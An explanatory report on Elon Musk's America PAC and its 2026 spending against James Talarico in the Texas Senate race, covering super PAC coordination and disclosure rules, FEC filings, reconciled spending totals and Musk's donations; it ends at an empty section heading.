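# America PAC's 2026 ad spending against James Talarico in the Texas Senate race

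## The Texas Senate race, America PAC and the rules for super PACs

America PAC is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded it in 2024 to help Donald Trump win back the presidency. In 2026 it spent more than $9 million opposing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for US Senate in Texas, and a smaller sum supporting the Republican, Ken Paxton. Talarico won the seat on November 3.

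Two other committees are easy to confuse with America PAC. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC of the Senate Republican leadership, created Texas PAC in 2026 to support Paxton. Musk also financed Texas PAC, which spent far more in the race than America PAC. Texas Majority PAC, whose question to the regulator is discussed below, is a Democratic group with no connection to either.

### The candidates and the seat

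Talarico, a state representative from Austin and a Presbyterian seminarian, beat US Representative Jasmine Crockett for the Democratic nomination in March. Paxton won election as state attorney general in 2014 and kept the office through a securities fraud indictment and a federal investigation. The Texas House impeached him in 2023, and the state Senate acquitted him. No court ever convicted him, and the fraud case ended in 2024 with Paxton paying nearly $300,000 in restitution (Beaumont 2026, *Ken Paxton has survived years of scandals. Can James Talarico change that?*).

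Paxton reached the general election by beating the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, in a runoff in late May. Cornyn's side spent roughly $100 million on advertising, much of it about Paxton's scandals, but Cornyn lost by nearly 28 percentage points, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Trump had endorsed Paxton before the runoff, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of advertising, but it does show that heavy spending in Texas doesn't guarantee a win.

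Greenwood (2026) notes in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. With a Republican vice president to break ties, Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to win control. Texas was not an obvious place to gain one, because Trump had carried the state by double digits in 2024 and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988. By the end of August, though, Raju, Svitek and Wright (2026) were reporting in *Republicans fret as Talarico bombards airwaves and Paxton awaits Trump team's cash* that the race could decide control of the chamber.

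Paxton was also short of money. The Texas Tribune put his fundraising at $16.8 million in early September, compared with $72 million for Talarico, and Senate Republican leaders had indicated that they would prioritize other states. Outside spending would therefore matter more for Paxton than for Talarico.

### America PAC before August 2026

In its first election, America PAC was as much a field operation as an advertiser. It spent $261 million in the 2024 cycle, most of it Musk's money, and reported more than $97 million in spending whose purpose included canvassing, in which paid workers knock on voters' doors. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that litigates over campaign finance, cites federal filings for both totals.

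In May 2025, weeks after a costly defeat in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, Musk promised to do "a lot less" political spending, but added that he would spend again if he saw a reason to. Mesa (2026) reports both remarks in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*. In June, Musk publicly fell out with Trump over the president's tax and spending bill, and in July he announced a new political party.

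Musk's retreat was short. By November 2025 he had authorized America PAC to spend more than $100 million on the midterms, according to press reports cited by The Texas Tribune. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to a different super PAC, which was backing a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky. America PAC reported no spending in 2026 until around the start of September, when it disclosed its first printing costs for House and Senate races around the country, with the largest share going to Texas.

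### What a super PAC may do

Federal law limits how much anyone may give to a candidate. For 2025–2026, an individual could give $3,500 per election and certain political committees could give $5,000. There is no limit on what a person or group may spend independently of the candidate. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, reasoning that money a candidate does not control is the spender's own speech and is less likely to serve as a bribe, whereas spending arranged with the candidate is a "disguised" contribution. In 2010, *Citizens United* extended the right to unlimited independent spending to corporations, and *SpeechNow* allowed groups to pool unlimited contributions for such spending. These groups are known as super PACs.

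So a great deal hangs on the word "independent". An independent expenditure has to meet two conditions:

- It expressly urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate.
- The spender did not make it in cooperation or consultation with the candidate, the candidate's committee or a party, or at their request or suggestion.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and enforces the rules, applies a three-part test to advertising. An ad is a "coordinated communication" if someone other than the candidate paid for it, its content is of a kind the rules cover, and the conduct of the two sides meets one of several standards. One standard is met if the spender learns of the campaign's private plans or needs in a substantial discussion.

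The content part depends mostly on whether the message is a "public communication". The term covers television, radio, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and internet messages placed for a fee on another person's website. If America PAC had planned a television spot, a mailer or a paid Facebook ad against Talarico with Paxton's campaign, the cost would have been a contribution to Paxton, and super PACs may not contribute to candidates.

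A post that nobody pays to place or promote falls outside the definition of a public communication and doesn't count toward the totals for paid advertising, however many people see it. America PAC posted about Talarico four times in the first days of September on X, which Musk owns.

### When the public learns of the spending, and of the donors

A super PAC files two kinds of report on different schedules. The faster one is the 24/48-hour report. Once a group's independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, it must report them within 48 hours, and it must file again for each additional $10,000. From the 19th day before the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

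The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets the 48-hour reporting deadline at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the second day after a message is distributed to the public, regardless of when the group paid for it. Most of America PAC's first Texas spending was dated August 20 but became public only around the start of September. That gap alone is not evidence of a late filing, because mailers may take days to get from the printer to the letterbox.

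In the report, the group gives the date, amount, payee and purpose of the expenditure. According to the Federal Register's *Reporting Multistate Independent Expenditures and Electioneering Communications* (2018), it must also name the candidate it supports or opposes and the office that candidate seeks. These details are enough to add up what a group spent against Talarico, but they show little about what the money bought, because the purpose can be a single word ("printing", in the August case) and the group does not have to attach the ad or say who received it. FEC guidance explains that the group lists the same expenditure again on a form called Schedule E in its next regular report, so adding the quick reports to the regular ones counts the money twice.

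Donors appear only in the regular reports. A committee files these quarterly or monthly and must itemize everyone who gave more than $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 52 Voting and Elections*, a summary of the statute. Two further reports bracket a general election. For a group on the quarterly schedule, the last months of the 2026 campaign worked out like this:

| Report | What it covered | Due | Names donors? |
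|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour | Independent expenditures through October 14 | Second day after distribution | No |
| 24-hour | Independent expenditures, October 15 to November 1 | Within 24 hours of distribution | No |
| October quarterly | July 1 to September 30 | October 15 | Yes |
| Pre-election | October 1 to October 14 | October 22 | Yes |
| Post-election | October 15 to November 23 | December 3 | Yes |

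If a donor gave to such a group in mid-August to pay for an ad that ran on August 20, the public would have learned the ad's cost by August 22 and the donor's name on October 15, eight weeks after the ad ran. A donation on October 16 could pay for ads throughout the last two weeks of the campaign, and the group would not have to disclose the donor's name until a month after the election.

The Texas race produced a large example involving a different group, the Senate Leadership Fund. Its ads boosting Paxton were already all over Texas television when Birenbaum and Serrano (2026) reported Musk's donation to the group on October 15, in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*. America PAC was widely known to be Musk's committee, but how much he had given it, and whether anyone else had given, came out on the same slow schedule.

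### Why canvassing is different

In January 2024 Texas Majority PAC asked the FEC about a plan to pay canvassers to visit voters at home, read them a script and leave literature. The group said it would consult federal candidates about the program and would learn their private plans in doing so. The commission voted four to two to approve *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024), which concluded that the rules on coordination did not cover this kind of activity, even when a group consulted candidates about it.

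The commission reasoned first that a paid canvass is not a public communication. The legal definition does not mention canvassing, so a canvass could only count under the catch-all phrase "general public political advertising". The commission reads that phrase as covering speakers who pay to reach an audience that someone else's platform has built up, as advertisers do with a newspaper or television station. A canvassing firm has no such audience; the group picks the voters and the firm's workers walk to the addresses. The commission added that talking face to face on a doorstep is a traditional grassroots activity and not mass media.

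Second, a general rule treats other coordinated spending as a contribution, but the commission applies it only to spending that does not pay for communications. Canvassing also falls outside this rule, because its scripts and leaflets are communications.

A super PAC may not coordinate a mass mailing with a campaign, and posting more than 500 copies of a leaflet within 30 days counts as one. But it may work with the candidate to plan a paid canvass like the one in the opinion, even if the canvassers hand the same leaflet to the same voters at the door. One limit is that the information canvassers record from voters has a market price, and a group that passes it to a campaign for less is making a contribution.

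The Campaign Legal Center sued in May 2026 to overturn the opinion. It argues that Congress made any spending coordinated with a candidate a contribution, without exceptions, and that the FEC avoided one regulation by treating canvassing as a communication and another by deciding it was not a public one. The argument has some force, because a federal appeals court rejected a similar FEC reading in 2024, about spending connected with unpaid internet messages. The Republican National Committee has asked to join the case on the other side. Its chairman, Joe Gruters, defended the opinion as allowing parties and candidates to work with grassroots groups on "exactly the kind of engagement our elections should encourage" (RNC, 2026).

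The opinion was issued to a state committee, but the law lets anyone whose activity is materially the same rely on it, and federal super PACs soon did. News reports in 2024 described America PAC as part of the Trump campaign's plan to use the new freedom. America PAC reported its canvassing as independent expenditures, and the Campaign Legal Center points out that none of the entries indicated whether the group had coordinated the work with a candidate. In 2026, America PAC ran a field campaign in Texas alongside its ads. When it reports an ad as an "independent expenditure," it is stating that Paxton's campaign was not involved, but the same label on a canvassing payment leaves open whether the campaign was.

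### Did the rules change during the campaign?

The rules for super PACs did not change when the Supreme Court decided *NRSC v. FEC* on June 30, 2026. The ruling struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. According to FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court reasoned that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of it, and that the limits on gifts to candidates, together with disclosure and the rules on earmarked gifts, already serve that purpose. Guo and Birenbaum (2026), in *Supreme Court gives Paxton boost with campaign finance ruling*, saw an advantage for Paxton, since national Republican committees had plenty of money and could now spend it in coordination with his campaign. The law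 firm Akin Gump noted in *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* that other restrictions on coordinated spending stayed in place, and America PAC's ads were still subject to them.

The canvassing opinion also remained in effect through the summer. The FEC docket for the Campaign Legal Center's suit, which runs to late July 2026, lists no ruling on the merits.

In June 2025 a federal district court ruled for the Campaign Legal Center after the FEC had dismissed a complaint against Last Best Place PAC. The complaint alleged that the group had reported ads as ordinary operating costs even though at least one expressly urged a vote for or against a candidate. The ruling set no new reporting deadline or form, but the case shows one way spending can be left out of a candidate's totals, since operating costs are not tied to a candidate's name.

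The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to issue opinions or approve enforcement, and it lost that quorum in the spring of 2025. It still had only two members on December 7, 2026, when *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Senate was about to vote on two more. The law stayed in force, and Garrett (2025) notes that the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases. FEC staff also kept publishing reports and flagging missing data. But throughout the general election campaign, the commission could not have ruled on a complaint that America PAC had filed late or worked with Paxton on an ad, and more than 300 older cases were already waiting.

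## How much America PAC spent, according to federal filings

By October 2026, America PAC had reported spending more than $9.4 million against Talarico and about $1.8 million for Paxton, roughly $11.2 million in total. The exact cutoff date for these figures is uncertain, but it falls before the end of the campaign, so $11.2 million is a minimum for the race.

### Growth from August to October

America PAC's first filing of the year listed 44 expenditures totaling $800,475.74, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The two largest, both in Texas, were $123,000 supporting Paxton and $123,000 opposing Talarico. Wheeler, in The Daily Wire, gives the combined Texas figure as $247,595, or 31% of the filing's total. He describes all of it as supporting Paxton, which is a fair description of America PAC's aim, but the group listed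 half of it as opposing Talarico.

Every entry lists its purpose as "printing," which The Texas Tribune takes to mean things like mailers, signs and flyers. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk boosts GOP spending advantage with return as 2026 juggernaut* also describes the entries as apparent mail advertising, spread over 15 House and Senate races.

Digital spending followed within days. On September 4, The Texas Tribune reported a Texas total of just under $250,000 for both sides together. On September 5, it reported $1.4 million in spending against Talarico alone, on "digital media and printing". More than $1.2 million of that had become public in about a day.

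The $2.4 million in WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (September 11, 2026) is more likely America PAC's running total in the race than new spending on top of its earlier sums. The Texas radio station put the combined spending of two major Republican PACs at just over $12 million. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, had bought $10 million of advertising the week before, which leaves a little over $2 million for everything America PAC had spent up to then.

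| Public by | Against Talarico | For Paxton | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | About $123,000 | About $123,000 | $247,595 |
| September 5 | $1.4 million | At least $123,000 | At least $1.5 million |
| September 11 | At least $1.4 million | At most $1 million | Nearly $2.4 million |
| October | More than $9.4 million | About $1.8 million | About $11.2 million |

By these figures, nearly four-fifths of the October total came after September 11. The mailers that news outlets covered at the start of September made up about 2% of that total.

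America PAC must have spent at least $11.2 million on the Texas race through Election Day. Every line of a 24/48-hour report includes a year-to-date total for the contest, so the last Texas line that America PAC filed for the period before the polls closed should show exactly how much it had spent on the two candidates together.

PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which compiles FEC filings, puts America PAC's general-election spending at $86.7 million across 42 decided races, counting filings through November 13. Texas accounted for 13% of that money even if America PAC spent nothing more there after the October count. The average for the 42 races was about $2.1 million, so America PAC spent more than five times the average on the Texas Senate race.

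### How negative was the spending?

America PAC listed $9.4 million against Talarico, which was 84% of the $11.2 million total and a little over $5 for every $1 it listed for Paxton. The first filing listed equal amounts against Talarico and for Paxton, so the difference came entirely from spending reported afterward.

The percentage depends on how America PAC filled in its federal filings. Each line lists one candidate and one amount, marked either "support" or "oppose". Many political ads praise one candidate and attack another, and the group has to split the cost of such an ad between two lines. Federal regulations require the group to base the split on the benefit each candidate can reasonably expect, measured for an ad by the share of space or time, but the group makes that judgment itself.

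MAGA Inc. reported its $10 million purchase in early September as half supporting Paxton and half opposing Talarico, and The Texas Tribune described the halves as positive and negative advertising. But the two 30-second spots MAGA Inc. posted both compared the candidates on taxes, with the line "Talarico? Higher taxes" followed by "Paxton? Lower taxes". If the money paid for those ads, MAGA Inc. split the cost of one kind of ad between the two categories.

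America PAC's first Texas spending may have worked the same way. The PAC reported two equal sums of about $123,000 for printing, mostly with the same date. These entries would look the same whether they covered a single mailer that named both men or two separate mailers with equal print runs.

An even split can't explain the totals after that first filing, because the amounts for the two sides are too far apart. America PAC must have paid for a good deal of material that it considered wholly or mainly an attack on Talarico. But the 84% is still a share of labels, and finding the proportion of ads that were negative would require looking at the ads.

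America PAC also seems to have spent a larger share of its money on attacks than other groups on its side. In late October, Semblen's *Texas Senate 2026 ads* (2026), an online tracker of political advertising, put outside spending at $220.9 million against Talarico and $95 million for Paxton. By that count, 70% of the outside money on the Republican side went to attacking Talarico. The gap between that and America PAC's 84% may be smaller than it looks, since the $95 million probably includes money spent backing Paxton in the primary, when there was no reason to attack Talarico.

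### Was it all digital advertising?

The first $123,000 or so that America PAC spent against Talarico paid for printing, as did part of the $1.4 million reported by September 5, so the campaign was not entirely digital. The more important question is whether printed material was a minor exception or whether mail, texts and canvassing made up a large share of the $9.4 million.

America PAC's stated plans suggest that a large share of its spending would go to turnout. At the end of July, *Musk's America PAC plans $100 million-plus effort to boost Republican turnout* (Ulmer and Kopecki, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the group would spend up to $120 million on getting Republicans to vote. A spokesman, Andrew Romeo, would not confirm the amount but said America PAC planned a "huge investment" in door-knocking. Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026) reported that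 America PAC would handle turnout, leaving other Republican groups free to concentrate on television. In mid-October, ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP's hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) still described America PAC as an operation to reach "low-propensity" Trump supporters, registered voters who often skip elections.

In a New York House race, America PAC had spent more than $500,000 by October 21 to help the Republican incumbent, Mike Lawler. EconoTimes' *America PAC Spends More Than $500,000 to Support Mike Lawler* (2026), which relays an analysis of federal filings by the news site Gothamist, reports that the largest share went to field work and a smaller share to digital advertising. The split could have been different in Texas, because a statewide race has far more voters per canvasser than a House district, which makes digital ads relatively more attractive. The jump in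 early September did include digital media.

A turnout campaign can also be a campaign against Talarico. If a canvasser spends a visit urging a voter to stop him, America PAC would tick "oppose" when it reports the canvasser's wages. That box shows which candidate the message concerned and which side it took. The medium is listed only in the "purpose" field.

America PAC was paying different companies for print and digital advertising in early October. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on October 5, lists payments to Caliber Contact, a firm in Alexandria, Virginia, for "printing" or "printing/postage" in House races in Arizona, California, Colorado and Washington. Most of these payments were between about $8,500 and $28,000. The report also lists $41,204.11 to IMGE LLC, a Washington firm, for "digital media" in a House race in Maine.

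The same two firms probably handled Texas. If they did, adding up the Texas entries by payee would separate most of the print advertising from most of the digital, and canvassers' wages or text messages should stand out as payments for other purposes. Until someone does this, the $9.4 million can accurately be described as spending against Talarico, but not as spending on digital ads alone.

### Why another count found only $1.3 million

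On October 1, Legum (2026) reported in *GOP super PAC quietly launches outlandish smear against Talarico*, published in the newsletter Popular Information, that America PAC had spent $1.3 million on digital ads. That figure and the $9.4 million count different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong or that America PAC spent the other $8.1 million on mail and canvassing.

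His figure covers only ads that attacked Talarico on transgender issues. It excludes any America PAC digital ads on other subjects, such as taxes or immigration, and any mailers or doorstep visits. The count runs from September 6, the day after the Tribune reported the first $1.4 million, to around October 1. It therefore misses most or all of that early spending, and the $9.4 million may include spending from later weeks.

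Restricting the count to one subject can greatly reduce the total. Legum put Texas PAC's spending on the same issue at just over $30 million. On the same day, *PAC spent $131 million in 17 days to rescue Paxton in Texas* (Caputo, 2026) reported a total for the group more than four times as large. Both figures can be right, because Texas PAC also ran ads about other things.

Legum's number could not have come from FEC reports, which don't record what an ad is about. To calculate spending by subject, someone has to watch the ads and match them with cost estimates from an ad archive or a tracking firm. The resulting figure is useful for studying the ads' message but is a poor guide to how much America PAC spent overall.

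### America PAC beside the other groups

Figures for different groups are only comparable if they come from about the same date, because Republican spending in Texas rose so fast in September. On September 5, America PAC had spent more than the Senate Leadership Fund, which had not yet spent anything on the Texas general election. A week later, KLIF's *$51.3M GOP Push Backs Paxton, Hits Talarico* (2026) reported that Texas PAC, the fund's new committee for the race, had made television reservations more than 20 times as large as America PAC's total to date.

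| Period | America PAC | Texas PAC | MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| To September 5 | $1.4 million (against Talarico only) | None reported | $10 million |
| To September 11–12 | Nearly $2.4 million | $51.3 million (reserved) | $10 million |
| September 6 to October 1, ads on transgender issues only | $1.3 million | Over $30 million | Over $4 million |
| To November 13 | At least $11.2 million | $181.9 million | $41.3 million in 65 races nationwide |

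The second row exaggerates the gap on that day because it compares reservations, which are bookings for airtime in the weeks ahead that the buyer can still change, with spending America PAC had already reported. The third row has the fairest comparison because one author applied the same definition to all three groups. Texas PAC's figure there is about 23 times America PAC's. In the last row, the ratio is at most 16 to one because America PAC's figure is a minimum.

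Caputo's figure of $131 million in 17 days for Texas PAC works out to $7.7 million a day. At that rate, Texas PAC would have spent America PAC's entire October total in about a day and a half.

America PAC's share of the outside money was small. Talarico (2026), in *The largest spending disparity in the country*, a fundraising message from September 18, put outside spending behind Paxton at $94 million for September alone. A candidate asking for donations has an incentive to exaggerate the threat, but the later totals are consistent with his figure. By late October, on Semblen's count, America PAC's $9.4 million was about 4% of everything outside groups had spent against Talarico, while Texas PAC accounted for half.

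The groups on Talarico's side also outspent America PAC. According to PaidForPolitics, Lone Star Rising PAC had spent $35.7 million on this race through November 13, and Texas Forever had spent $27.5 million. Their combined total is more than five times America PAC's October figure and about a third of what Texas PAC spent.

Much of the $98.7 million that Semblen records as outside spending against Paxton came from Republicans, so adding all of it to this figure would be a mistake. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported during the campaign that most of the independent expenditures up to that point had gone toward opposing Paxton before the primary and the runoff, when he was running against Cornyn.

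Totals for outside groups also exclude the candidates' campaign money. Talarico's campaign had raised $146.3 million by October 14, compared with $22.3 million for Paxton's, according to Semblen. Candidates also pay less than PACs for the same time on broadcast television and radio, so Talarico's campaign got more airtime per dollar than Texas PAC did. The discount does not apply to streaming and digital advertising, where The Texas Tribune describes campaigns and PACs as equal players. Any money America PAC spent on digital ads therefore bought about as much as it would have for Talarico.

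### What the filings leave out

The payee in a 24/48-hour report is usually a contractor. An entry such as "IMGE LLC, digital media" doesn't show whether the money went to Facebook, YouTube or a streaming service, or how much the firm kept as its fee. Entries for mail don't include the number of households that received it. One $50,000 report could be for a leaflet sent to every likely Republican voter in one county, and another for a video that people across Texas skipped.

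Even the number of separate efforts can be unclear. America PAC's October 5 report has two lines for "printing/postage" in support of Congressman David Valadao's California race, each for $28,001.36. These may be two mailings that cost the same, or America PAC may have entered one mailing twice. The running total is the same on both lines, so it does not settle the question.

Operating costs such as salaries, polling, legal fees and voter data can support a campaign against Talarico without appearing in the $9.4 million, as can transfers to other committees. A committee's total payments can far exceed its reported independent spending. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $471.2 million in payments between January 1 and November 23, more than 11 times the independent spending that PaidForPolitics attributes to the committee in decided general-election races. Transfers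 can account for such differences. When the Senate Leadership Fund gave Texas PAC $158 million, the ads that followed counted as Texas PAC's expenditures, not the fund's.

Two correct totals for the same group can also differ because they end on different dates. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action, INC. (AFP Action)* (2026) lists $83.6 million under "spent" and $104.9 million under "outside spending" for another conservative committee. Outside spending is only part of what a committee spends, but here it is the larger figure because it includes late reports through November 20, while the "spent" figure comes from regular reports through October 14. America PAC's totals could differ for the same reason, since a figure from its October regular report would miss the last weeks before the election.

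No one outside America PAC checks an entry before it becomes public. America PAC itself chose whether to label the spending "support" or "oppose" and worded its purpose. The person who signs the form certifies, under penalty of perjury, only that the spending was independent. Chris Young, whom Axios identifies as Musk's top political adviser, signed the October 5 report.

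## Who paid for America PAC

Elon Musk provided almost all of America PAC's money. The PAC's reports for the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 show $47.4 million in contributions. All other donors together gave less than $8,000 of that, and Musk gave the rest, partly in his own name and partly through United States of America Inc., a Texas company he controls. He then gave more than $76 million in the third quarter of 2026 and about the same amount again in the first two weeks of October.

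The news accounts of those later gifts report Musk's contributions but not the committee's total receipts, so another large donor could have contributed in the fall, though that would be surprising. In a complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) describes America PAC as "almost entirely funded" by Musk, who personally gave it more than $230 million in the 2024 cycle.

### The gifts by date

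| Period | From Musk and his company | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $45.3 million | July 31, 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | $2.9 million (all donors) | January 31, 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | $2.1 million | July 15, 2026 |
| July–September 2026 | More than $76 million | October 15, 2026 |
| October 1–14, 2026 | $76.8 million | October 22, 2026 |
| After October 14, 2026 | $40.9 million, of which $20 million went back | December 3, 2026 |

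The money America PAC raised in 2025 had little to do with the Senate race. Its mid-2025 report lists five cash gifts from Musk between February 18 and April 11, totaling $17.95 million, and another $27.4 million in goods and services from his company. Wisconsin's Supreme Court election took place during that period. Over the full year, the PAC spent $50.2 million and reported only $87,134 of it as independent expenditures in federal races (FEC, 2026). Voter lists from 2025 may have been useful later, but the PAC had only $275,108 left at the end of December.

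Six months later, America PAC still had only $274,171 in the bank, according to its July 2026 report, which covers the period through June 30. That was less than the $800,000 of printing it disclosed around the start of September, so Musk must have put in new money over the summer. The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms with 800000 for Republicans*, citing Reuters, reported in early September that the PAC had been holding $50 million from him and had a funding target of up to $120 million.

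Musk gave well over that target. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Pours Another $76.7M Into GOP Midterm Push* (2026) reports the early October gifts, citing the pre-election filing. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) relays CNBC's reading of the post-election report, which lists final contributions of $37.8 million in two installments before the vote and $3.1 million in goods and services just after it. America PAC then refunded Musk $20 million, more than half of the two installments.

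### United States of America Inc.

Musk's company gives America PAC "in-kind" contributions, which are goods or services instead of money. When the company pays a contractor on the PAC's behalf, the PAC reports the value as a gift from the company. It then lists the same amount again under Musk's name, as a "partnership attribution" to the person behind the company. The PAC's totals count each gift once, but adding up the individual lines would count it twice.

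From April to June 2026, every itemized contribution to America PAC took this form. The largest was $374,983 for voter data consulting. The company also covered $33,000 of web services, about $48,000 in fees for administering a petition, and $10,147 in "petition incentives".

In 2024, America PAC offered people $47 for each voter they recruited to sign a petition supporting the First and Second Amendments. Signers left their contact details, which the PAC could use to find likely Trump voters and get them to the polls. United States of America Inc. mailed the checks. America PAC reported more than $81 million of the incentive costs as in-kind gifts from the company, so its filings list the company but not the people who received the money.

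The Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC in April 2026 to investigate, arguing that the company existed to influence a federal election and therefore should have registered as a political committee. Registering would have required it to itemize its payments to anyone who received more than $200. The facts about the checks are solid, since America PAC said on its website that the company was processing them on its behalf. The legal claim is less certain because it depends on the company's "major purpose". The main evidence is that neither the Campaign Legal Center nor a New York Times investigation could find the company doing anything else, but a private company can do a good deal without leaving a public record. The FEC could not rule on the complaint because it lacked a quorum.

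Mesa calls United States of America Inc. a nonprofit, but the Texas registration attached to the complaint lists it as a for-profit corporation with Musk as sole director. The PAC's bookkeeping also suggests it is not a nonprofit, because it attributes the company's gifts to Musk, and a nonprofit has no owner to attribute gifts to. Either way, the company did not conceal Musk as the donor, because his name appears directly below each of its gifts. The arrangement did obscure where the money ended up in 2024.

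### Why the published totals differ

ABC News reported that Musk had given America PAC more than $76 million. Less than three weeks later, Mesa reported $216 million. The figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. ABC News counted July to September 2026, while Mesa counted the election cycle from January 2025 through October 14, 2026. Adding the PAC's receipts for 2025, the first half of 2026 and early October to ABC's figure gives about $203 million.

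That leaves about $13 million unexplained. The likelier explanation is that the company made more in-kind gifts over the summer, which Mesa's total includes but ABC's doesn't. Double counting of the company's gifts probably isn't the cause, because it would have added at least $28 million. America PAC's October quarterly report would show which explanation is right, since it has to list the company's gifts separately.

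The totals for Musk's giving to all groups range from $276 million to $515 million. The lowest comes from the New York Times and covers July to September. According to Colvin (2026), in *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests*, an Associated Press story, America PAC's spokesman Andrew Romeo confirmed it before the filing deadline. It breaks down as follows:

- $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund
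- $76 million to America PAC
- $20 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for House Republicans
- $10 million to Lone Star Liberty PAC, which supported Paxton
- $10 million to the Republican Governors Association
- $2 million to the Republican Attorneys General Association

De Guzman's *How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (2026) added the earlier part of the cycle and put the total at roughly $366 million. Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Musk's Election-Cycle Donations Top $445 Million Ahead of Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg count that included the first half of October. Mesa's $445.6 million, also through October 14, appears to be the same count or a very similar one.

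The $474 million figure, another New York Times count, came out the day before the election. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *'I've done enough'* that it draws on both state and federal filings. Mesa's figure omits gifts to groups that don't file with the FEC and all gifts after October 14. The late gifts to America PAC can't account for the $28 million difference, because they were not yet public when the Times published its count. State-level gifts probably account for most of it. The governors' and attorneys general associations together received $12 million, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, received $5.5 million over the cycle. About $11 million remains unexplained.

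Two final totals appeared in December. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes Bloomberg, and Porter gives CNBC's figure of $515 million. These appear to be the two earlier counts with the same $40.9 million in late money added, since $445.6 million becomes $486.5 million and $474 million becomes $514.9 million.

| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
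| $276 million | Colvin | July–September 2026 |
| $366 million | de Guzman | The cycle up to the October gifts |
| $445.6 million | Mesa | Federal filings through October 14 |
| $474 million | Stanciuc | Federal and state filings before the election |
| $486 million | Political Wire | The $445.6 million plus late gifts |
| $515 million | Porter | The $474 million plus late gifts |

Neither December figure seems to subtract the $20 million refund. Without it, Musk's giving comes to about $466 million on the federal count or $495 million on the broader one. By any of these counts, he gave far more than the next largest donors, Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, whom Mesa puts at $150 million.

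### The larger route into Texas

Musk paid for much more advertising against Talarico through the Senate Leadership Fund than through his own PAC. On September 9, the first day of a Republican convention in Dallas, he gave the fund $75 million. The next day the fund transferred the same amount to Texas PAC. On September 23 he gave the fund another $83 million, which it also transferred a day later. ABC News found these dates in the October filings.

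The filings list amounts and dates but no instruction from Musk, and the fund did not immediately answer ABC's request for comment. Still, the transfers seem unlikely to be a coincidence, because two matching sums moved within a day, one of them an odd figure like $83 million, and went to a committee with a single purpose. CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group* described the money as a "nine-figure assist" to Paxton, and ABC News concluded that Musk appeared to be Texas PAC's chief sponsor.

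The $158 million was about 14 times what America PAC had reported spending on the race by October, and equal to 87% of what Texas PAC spent through November 13. Because of Musk's gifts, Republican Senate leaders did not have to choose between Paxton and their candidates in other states.

Traceable spending on the Texas Senate race comes to about $179 million, including the $10 million that Musk's trust gave Lone Star Liberty PAC and America PAC's $11.2 million. Mesa puts Musk's support for Paxton at more than $200 million but doesn't itemize it. Some of the difference may come from the operating costs of America PAC's field campaign in Texas and from later weeks of its advertising that weren't counted.

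Reid Hoffman, a billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn, put $16.5 million into supporting Talarico, according to Mesa. That was more than America PAC's reported spending in the race but about a tenth of what Musk sent through the Senate Leadership Fund.

### What voters could find out before Election Day

A Texan who received an America PAC mailer in August could easily have learned that Elon Musk was behind it. The group's website said "PAC Founded By Elon Musk", and its most recent federal report listed him as the source of virtually all its money. But the filings did not show how large the effort would become. Until mid-October, they showed that the committee had raised $2.1 million all year.

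No filing connected Texas PAC to Musk, however, until October 15. It had already spent $131 million by October 1, according to Caputo's count, so Texans saw most of the ads Musk paid for before they could have known he had paid for them.

The first news of Musk's giving, Colvin's story on October 12, described the $158 million as a gift to the main super PAC supporting Republican Senate candidates. It linked only the $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC to Paxton. The transfers to Texas PAC became public on October 15, leaving opponents less than three weeks to campaign on them before the election. Talarico did so on October 20, posting that Musk was trying to buy the seat.

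The pre-election report on October 22 covered America PAC's finances through October 14, and the next report came in December. Before the election, voters therefore could not have known about the last $37.8 million, roughly a fifth of what Musk gave America PAC between July and Election Day.

Donor records cannot link a gift to a particular ad. Musk gave to America PAC as a whole, and it divided its money among more than 40 races, so the records cannot show whether he asked for any of it to be spent against Talarico. That matters less than it would for a PAC with many donors, since nearly all the money was his.

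### The reasons Musk gave, and the ones his critics saw

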